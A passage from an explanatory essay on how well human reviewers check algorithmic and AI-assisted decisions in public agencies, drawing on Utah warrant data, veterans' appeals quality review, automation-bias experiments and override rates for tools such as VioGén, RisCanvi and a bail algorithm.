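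The formula applies when leaving an error in place is as harmful as spoiling a correct output. If leaving an error is *k* times as harmful, the break-even rate falls to *f* / (*k* × *d* + *f*), which is about 0.3% when *k* is 5. At an error rate of 0.2%, review does more good than harm only if *k* is above about seven. An agency could reasonably accept that ratio for refusals of housing or medical care, but it would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth 333 hours of staff time.

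To use the formula, an agency has to know how well its reviewers perform. It can estimate *d* by planting mistakes, but to estimate *f* it also has to plant files it knows are correct.

### Why reviewers catch less than they could

The example also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, which is probably too generous. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people can still see the rare target but become more inclined to answer that it is absent. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a similar change among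 caseworkers would reduce false overrides as well as the number of errors caught.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Reading a claimant's file is also slower than scanning a picture, and an error in it may have no distinctive appearance. Caseworkers probably do miss more errors when errors are rare, but the experiments are a poor guide to how many more.

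Reviewers also depend on whoever prepares the file. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. A manager who has not studied the options will usually approve the proposal of a subordinate who has, so the subordinate has the real authority. In a simplified version of their model, the manager gains this much by studying the options too:

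*B* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

Here *B* is the value of the best option to the manager, *s* is the chance that the subordinate has studied the options, and *a* is the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also the best one for the manager. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but software can take the subordinate's place. If it always makes a recommendation (*s* = 1) and is right 98% of the time (*a* = 0.98), a reviewer who studies the file gains only 2% of *B*. As the software improves, signing without reading becomes more sensible, and the official keeps formal authority while the software, or whoever configured it, has real authority. An agency can return some real authority to reviewers by letting them gather their own information, for instance by phoning the claimant.

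Agencies often make agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing, as Nevada plans to do for its referees in unemployment appeals. If disagreeing takes an extra half-hour, a reviewer with a mild doubt will often approve anyway.

Quotas have a similar effect. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file can finish 21 in a seven-hour day. An agency that expects 60 leaves an average of at most seven minutes for each, even if it tells reviewers to read carefully. If hurried reviewers object less often, managers may take the low override rate as proof that the software is reliable and raise the quota again.

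Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors as they lose practice at deciding cases themselves, as Bainbridge feared would happen to control-room operators. Suppose the share of errors they catch falls from 70% to 40% while they still spoil 1% of correct outputs. The error rate at which review fixes as many outputs as it spoils then rises from 1.4% to 2.4%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, reviewers who used to fix 14 errors and spoil about 10 correct outputs in every 1,000 now fix eight and still spoil about 10. Automation bias, which experimenters have studied directly, can lower the catch rate further.

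### Search warrants in Utah

Most of these pressures exist without AI. American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. The judge must find *probable cause*, which is enough evidence for a reasonable person to think that a crime has probably occurred and that the search will produce evidence of it. In Utah, an officer fills in an electronic template and the judge on call receives a text or an email. According to the Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), a judge who finds probable cause clicks a green thumbs-up, and one who does not clicks a red thumbs-down and can send the officer comments.

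In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 warrant applications that officers in Utah made between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system records to the second when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides, so the researchers could measure how long each review took. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. The median review lasted three minutes, and more than one in ten lasted a minute or less.

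Refusals took a median of almost seven minutes, compared with less than three for approvals. In theory a refusal could be quicker, since a judge can stop reading at the first missing requirement but must find all of them to approve. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Judges also have to spend time giving a reason for a refusal, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant from what the officer has already written.

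Longer applications hardly took longer to review. The correlation between an application's word count and the time a judge spent on it was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. De Figueiredo, in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, sees this as a sign of "perfunctory reading". A few reviews that lasted many hours, perhaps because a judge left a file open, can hide a pattern in the rest, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant and other factors, every 600 extra words added about a minute. Even that pace is much faster than the average of 238 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction.

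Judges have offered innocent explanations for quick approvals. Todd Shaughnessy, a district judge, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that an officer may submit as many as 70 applications for one crime scene with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. He also said that requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood can take less than 30 seconds. An officer may also have phoned the judge beforehand, though judges told de Figueiredo and colleagues that such calls were fairly rare. When the researchers left out drunk-driving cases, near-identical applications and resubmissions in turn, their main results barely changed. Some approvals are hard to explain in any of these ways. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The application was nearly 2,700 words long, and reading all of it in that time would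 have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute.

The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, but they did not make the corrections it suggested. Its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The researchers say they investigated several concerns that judges and administrators raised, including a software glitch that could have restarted the clock partway through a review. They found no evidence of the glitch, but admit that their version of the data probably would not have revealed it.

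Much of the gap between the study's three minutes and the judiciary's 12 comes from comparing a median with a mean. The study's median was three minutes, but its mean was nine, even after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. For example, nine reviews of three minutes and one of 93 minutes have a median of three and a mean of 12. The judiciary's figure is therefore compatible with half of all reviews taking about three minutes or less.

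### Whether good applications explain the approvals

Michael Drechsel, a state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that time was the wrong measure and that the question was whether judges approve searches without probable cause. Perhaps they seldom do, because officers send them good applications. Officers want quick approvals, so those who expect a close reading have reason to hold back weak applications or gather more evidence first. Review would then work mainly by deterring weak applications, and a high approval rate would be a sign of its success.

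The approval rate cannot show whether review has become routine approval, and neither can a low override rate. Suppose judges refuse 7% of all applications and never refuse a good one. That could mean that 7% were bad and the judges caught them all, that 14% were bad and they caught half, or that 35% were bad and they caught a fifth. Only an independent check of a random sample, including refused applications, could distinguish these cases.

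The researchers could not do that, because they had the text of only the approved applications. Máximo Langer, a law professor who reviewed the study favourably for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that it has no baseline for how many applications judges should approve. The researchers read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with little basis for probable cause. In one, police wanted DNA from two people because there was a stolen gun under a car seat, but did not explain how DNA would help. In a separate sample of very quick approvals, the researchers found that a judge had taken 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone", with no owner specified. They think the mistake probably did no harm, but as written the warrant covered anybody's rose gold iPhone.

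Differences between judges are harder to explain by the quality of the applications. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. The researchers inferred from the duty rota which judge had refused an application, so the figures for individual judges are less certain than the overall rate. But police officers told them they often hold an application back until a more favourable judge is on call. If so, lenient judges probably receive weaker applications than strict judges do, and still approve a larger share of them.

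Drechsel said the courts had not seen judges approve warrants improperly, but the courts have few ways of finding out. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune he had seen only two such challenges in six years. Steve Burton, who led the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, pointed out that people whose homes the police search without finding anything never bring such a challenge. Judges also seldom learn whether the searches they approved found what the officer expected, so they get little feedback that could improve their judgment.

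Experience may make review quicker without making it better. Reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served, which could reflect either skill or habit. Officers also submitted more applications, up from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. The researchers suspect this was partly because the electronic system made it easier to apply. But reviews were already quick before the system existed. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and recorded a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

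In 2019 defence lawyers and the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed that Utah judges be required to write down or highlight the part of an application that showed probable cause. Approving an application would then have taken some of the effort that refusing one already does. Shaughnessy called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Burton replied that a judge who approves a good application without reading it is right by coincidence. A minimum review time would be simpler, but the researchers doubt it would work, because officers would wait longer and judges might read no more than before. They prefer random audits, in which other judges review a sample of a colleague's decisions.

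### Quality review of veterans' appeals

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals audited its judges' draft decisions. The judges hear appeals from veterans who disagree with VA's decisions on their claims. Before the judges issued their decisions, the Board sent a random 5–10% of the drafts to a team of full-time lawyers for quality review. A lawyer who found a legal error wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to have fewer decisions overturned by the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, the court above it.

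The Board chose the drafts at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike, and any later difference in outcomes would be the effect of the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared the two groups using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. This is stronger evidence than Utah's approval rates because the researchers could compare how the cases fared in court without having to decide which ones were right.

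The reviewers were specialists whose job was to find mistakes, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by Daniel Ho and David Marcus, who co-wrote the study, says that the reviewers graded leniently. They found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

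That last figure does not mean three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the court can send back a decision for an inadequate explanation even if the result is right. But neither point explains why reviewers and judges looking at the same decisions differed by a factor of six.

Ho and Marcus blame the way the Board used the reviewers' findings. The Board published the share of reviewed drafts without errors as its accuracy rate, and cited it in annual reports and at congressional hearings. Flagging an error could lead to a better decision, but it also made the Board look worse. Suppose reviewers flag six drafts in every 100, so the Board reports 94% accuracy. If they adopt a standard closer to the court's and flag 20, more veterans may get a sound decision the first time, but reported accuracy drops to 80%. Ho and colleagues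 conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. One of them, David Ames, who used to run the review office, said the lawyers had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number", according to Medical Xpress (2019).

The result is therefore evidence against this programme, but only weak evidence against having lawyers read drafts. If reviewers found errors in 6% of the drafts they read, a judge who accepted every memo would still have changed only 6% of those drafts. A team that applied the court's standard, and whose findings did not affect the Board's reputation, might do better.

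The Board's judges also worked under heavy quotas. Ho and Marcus report that a judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. In a 40-hour week, that allows about an hour and a half per case. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." In 2018 the Board decided 62% more cases than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy. The increase came after the study period, so it cannot explain the study's result, but it is another reason to doubt the accuracy rate.

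The Government Accountability Office found some of the same problems when it audited the Board's quality process in 2023. GAO could not verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data and had no written procedure for calculating the rate. Over three years the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. The Board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors. GAO told the Board to monitor what judges did with reviewers' feedback, including whether they corrected the errors.

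Board officials said in June 2024 that judges must now state in writing whether they agree with a reviewer and whether they are fixing the error. They rejected a recommendation to study how consistently judges decide cases, arguing that judges should be independent and free from pressure. GAO lists all four of its recommendations as open, although its latest notes on the Board's progress date from 2024. The written replies should at least let the Board count how often a memo changes a decision. To find out whether the changes help veterans, the Board would have to compare again how reviewed and unreviewed cases fare in court.

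## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

The Utah courts and the Board of Veterans' Appeals could not easily tell how many mistakes a reviewer missed, because nobody knew for certain which decisions were wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, and sometimes by writing incorrect advice themselves. They compare people who see the advice with people who don't, or people who see it at different times.

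### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in case review.

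To put scores from different tasks on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, so a *g* of 0.5 means that the pair did better by half a standard deviation.

Most of those experiments used older prediction tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first set. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage.

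| Comparison | Older experiments (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both sets, people did better with AI than without it, but the results would have been better still if the whole task had been left to either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 data, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

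An agency that already has the software and is deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare reviewers and software together with the software alone. In the 2024 data, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better than people. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. One of the pooled experiments drew participants from the same pool for two tasks, and used the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Compared with using the AI alone, involving people therefore led to 40 more mistakes per 1,000 hotel reviews and 170 fewer per 1,000 bird identifications. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when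 to distrust the machine.

This is awkward for case review. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, as Green pointed out, so those staff are in the same position as the hotel reviewers. More offices will be in that position as AI improves.

But the averages are a poor guide to any one office, because in both sets more than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The scores also usually give every mistake the same weight, although wrongly refusing someone housing may do more harm than wrongly granting it. In the 2026 data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers warn that this is only a correlation.

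### Stepping in at the wrong moments

Reviewers can make results worse even when they don't rubber-stamp recommendations. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

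Participants who had to accept the model's recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often, but their changes raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. They changed 63% of the recommendations but did not focus on the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the quarter with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and when they adjusted a recommendation with a large error, they changed it by less.

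That may be less damning than it sounds, because the participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a pupil did far better than those facts suggested, neither the model nor the reviewer had any information that could have predicted it. A caseworker who can phone the claimant is better placed to find what the model missed. The experiment is stronger evidence about reviewers who see only the information the software has already used.

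Participants' greater willingness to use the model fits Green's second claim, that promising human review makes people more willing to accept an algorithm. But the participants were choosing between a model and another person's guess, and most preferred the model anyway.

### Following the machine or one's own opinion

Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is, partly because they measure it differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment with mock parole decisions, measures how often participants agreed with the AI. The experiment also measured accuracy, without which the agreement rate means little, because people will often agree with an AI that is usually right. Other researchers count only how often people follow wrong advice. A stricter test is to give some participants the same advice from a human expert, because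 people may defer to advice whoever gives it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used that stricter test on a public-sector task. Participants evaluated teachers and were given a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. This is *selective adherence*, which means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. Selective adherence did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after a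 scandal over discriminatory software in Dutch childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials unusually careful.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This helps when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means that a prejudiced officer is likely to ignore a correction from fair software.

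The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a much larger experiment on discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, none of whom were acting as public officials. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

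One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. On their own, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, even though the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice.

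The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy unit, concludes from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but the experiment tested oversight under difficult conditions. The researchers paid participants for picking productive applicants, not for preventing discrimination, and most participants would have earned more by following the generic AI than they did by making their own choices. An official who was told to look for discrimination, and was not rewarded for ignoring it, might do better. The data also give little support to selective adherence, since the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

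People also followed biased advice in an American hiring experiment. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then, in later rounds, with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in the trade magazine HRD.

### Amateurs and professionals

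Many of these participants had never done the job they were tested on. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine experiments that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where workers earn more by finishing quickly. They were given problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four experiments that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work. Where experts doing familiar work did show bias, it was much weaker.

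Military training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public, and finds the cadets less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its cadets, so they might have been less prone to the bias before any training.

However, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) justifies using ordinary people in its experiments by citing earlier research on justice algorithms in which professionals and laypeople behaved alike. Expertise probably matters most where it gives the reviewer information about the case. For example, an experienced benefits officer knows which documents an honest claimant is likely to lack, but nobody is an expert on whether a particular stranger will commit another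 crime.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If reviewers see the machine's answer first, they may adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. An agency could prevent this by making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output. Agudo and colleagues tested this with a task modelled on RisCanvi, software that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend.

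Researchers paid 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw its assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first.

| Share of participants who were correct | Saw the advice first | Judged first |
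| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgment, when the advice was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Confirming or changing the wrong advice | 34% | 43% |
| Own judgment in both cases with right advice | 63% | 35% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong advice did better at first, but many abandoned a correct answer once they saw the advice. The remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be chance. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure, and few adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, ten followed the AI, and 32 chose "medium".

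A second experiment had 260 paid participants, nine cases and clearer evidence, with the AI wrong in three of the cases. Again, people who judged before seeing the advice were closer to the evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had already seen the wrong advice. After everyone had seen the advice, only about 30% in either group got all three of the cases with wrong advice right. When the advice was right, judging first had been a large disadvantage in the first experiment but was no disadvantage in the second.

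Other researchers have had better results. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's score.

An agency that wants the benefit should probably keep the first judgment on file and not let the reviewer quietly replace it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should give a second opinion and somebody else should settle any disagreement. This would take a lot of time if people and the AI often disagreed, as they did in the first experiment even when the AI was right.

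Checking advice also takes reviewers' time. If asylum caseworkers had to decide what a claim was about before seeing the Home Office tool's summary, they would have to read the whole transcript first, and the tool would save no time. Requiring this for a random tenth of cases would use up only 38 of the 383 hours saved per 1,000 cases. The agency could then measure how much the summary influenced caseworkers in the other nine-tenths.

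### Prompts that force a pause

Recording one's own answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Other forms include checklists and having to consider why the machine might be wrong. The best-known experiment is by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues in 2021. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less than those who saw it first. No version of the task removed over-reliance completely. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

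Frustration matters more at work than in a short experiment. A caseworker who has to tick "I have considered whether this is wrong" on 60 files a day will soon tick it without thinking.

Forcing also fails on some tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, especially among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing may have worked better in the food experiment because people can work out the answer by thinking longer about a plate of food, while thinking longer about a patient's future may only produce another guess.

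### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help a reviewer see where the machine went wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from them in the older experiments they pooled, and the Dutch police officers did not trust the system more when it gave explanations. In the 2026 data, people who worked with generative AI improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. This is again a correlation, but one possible reason is that generative AI can write out its reasoning in full, while older tools often listed only the factors that counted for or against someone.

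The Stanford finding that Spatola cites comes from five experiments with 731 participants, according to *AI Watchdog*. Explanations helped mainly when they made checking easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when shown part of a solution than when given no explanation, and less still when shown the whole solution. By this reasoning, a line-by-line benefit calculation is useful because an official can check each line in seconds, but it doesn't help to tell the official that a claimant's age raised the risk score, because the official can't judge whether it should have.

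The European hiring experiment shows another limit. The screen listed a grade for each characteristic, so professionals with the generic AI could see that it gave men a plus and women a minus. They still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's.

### The effort of disagreeing and the fear of blame

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

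One remedy is to make reviewers give a reason when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, much like the Utah proposal that judges highlight the passage showing probable cause. The labelling experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied the effort of correcting rather than agreeing. If each reason took two minutes to write, 1,000 files would take about 33 extra hours. Reviewers might also learn to paste in a stock sentence, so a useful rule would make them cite something specific to the file, such as the document that proves the claimant's income.

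Making reviewers accountable can also help, depending on what they have to answer for. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that volunteers using an automated aid made fewer errors of automation bias if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The study used a laboratory task and much older technology. At work, accountability can also make people defer to the machine, as it does for doctors who fear prosecution if they overrule a high NarxCare score. To encourage independent judgment, an agency would have to hold reviewers as responsible for agreeing with a mistake as for overriding a correct output.

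### Planted mistakes and lighter workloads

Airports keep screeners alert to threats they almost never see by using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards shows screeners whether they noticed. This counters the prevalence effect, because screeners see a "weapon" fairly often. It also gives screeners feedback, which neither the Zurich students nor the European professionals had. Several of the professionals complained in interviews that they could not tell whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

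A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims. Suppose two in every 1,000 outputs are wrong. Adding 18 invented files with known errors to each 1,000 real ones would raise the error rate reviewers see from 0.2% to about 2%. At 20 minutes a file, checking the invented files would take six hours, on top of 333 hours for the real ones. The agency would have to keep the invented claims out of its payments and statistics. It should also add invented files that are correct, since people who expect more errors also raise more false alarms. The evidence from airports may not carry over fully, because a misapplied rule about savings has no recognisable shape to look for, as a gun does.

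Giving reviewers fewer files would leave more time for each, but that may not be enough if the work is tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on students near a grade boundary. These findings show how participants experienced the work, not how many errors each method catches. Checking only known weaknesses would also miss new kinds of error, so an agency that did this would still need to check some files at random.

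### From an hour's task to a career

Experiments usually end before habits form. Participants judged nine criminal cases, 12 pairs of applicants or 20 pupils, as many as a busy caseworker might get through in a day. Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Agudo and colleagues always gave correct advice on the first case in their second experiment, to give participants some confidence in the AI, but an official may see hundreds of correct outputs before the first serious mistake.

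The stakes are also different. The Zurich students could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and nobody lost a school place if a prediction was wrong. Real consequences might make officials more careful than the students, but might equally make them more afraid to depart from the software's advice.

Most experiments also leave out colleagues and managers. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer instructions on when to override an AI. If an employer has bought the software and expects staff to use it, such professionals may follow its advice far more at work than they did alone in the study.

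Researchers use artificial tasks partly because real data can be hard to get. According to HRD, Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American hiring experiment, said that getting real-world hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data are sensitive and raise privacy concerns.

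## What officials' overrides do in deployed systems

An official who overrides an algorithm's score can change whether someone goes to jail or gets police protection. Researchers have used records of these decisions to study how often officials override scores and, in a few places, whether anyone is better off when they do.

### How often officials disagree

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is to suffer it again. The estimate determines how much protection she gets. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reports findings by The New York Times, officers are taught to overrule the estimate when the evidence calls for it, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System*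 (2022) gives the same figure, citing a 2014 study.

In Catalonia's prisons, about 100 staff, called validators, check the results of RisCanvi, the tool for predicting reoffending that Agudo and colleagues imitated in their experiment. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, who runs the region's rehabilitation service, as saying that the tool and the validators agree "in 95% of cases, if not more".

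American bail judges can be more willing to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm in 18% of all cases and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

These rates partly reflect the rules for disagreeing with a tool. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues report that officers could raise the risk level but not lower it in the version of VioGén that Spain used until 2024. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it unchanged, which would look like agreement in the statistics. Officers also had to write an extra report to change a level, according to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026). The UK Home Office reportedly makes immigration staff explain why they reject a tool's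 recommendation but not why they accept one.

Override rates also don't always show what staff think of a tool. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that scored unemployed people on their details and interview answers. The score determined each person's profile, and so which kinds of help they could apply for, according to GISWatch. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Someone looking only at how often staff changed profiles could have missed this.

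### What an override rate can show

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Official figures from 2014, which AlgorithmWatch reports, show that RisCanvi rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. About 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended, and that the tool's prediction was wrong for about 410. If validators changed 5% of the results, or 50 per 1,000, they corrected at most about one in eight of the wrong predictions.

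The validators may not deserve much blame for this. Somebody with a 30% chance of reoffending will probably not reoffend, so a prediction can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. The prison service has also changed RisCanvi's cut-offs since 2014 to reduce false alarms. Martínez Cristóbal summarises a 2024 audit by the company Dribia Data Research, however, which found that the full assessment now missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently.

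Leaving a score unchanged can have terrible consequences. The New York Times found that, of 98 women whose killings a judicial review had covered, VioGén had rated 55 as at negligible or low risk. Officers had the power to raise those ratings. The ratings may still have been useful. If 90% of all women in the system had ratings that low, for example, the other 10% would account for 43 of the 98 killings, making their risk about seven times as high.

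The ratings that officers did raise are even harder to judge, because a higher rating brings more protection, which may prevent the attack. If no attack follows, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the extra protection may have worked.

### The outcome nobody observes

Bail decisions raise a similar problem, which researchers have partly solved. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial. The court can find out whether he would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases him. So when the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains him instead, nobody can check the override against an outcome.

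Judges try to detain the riskier people, so researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. They could instead assume first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have behaved badly. Angelova and colleagues did this and found that between 0% and 98% of the judges might be worse than the algorithm.

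The study uses the court's rota, in which about 60 judges take turns on duty. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Among defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% might see 12% of those released miss a hearing or get arrested again, while judges who release 90% might see 14%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the court followed the algorithm at that cut-off and released all these defendants.

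For each judge, the researchers then found the cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge did, and calculated

*D* = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub>

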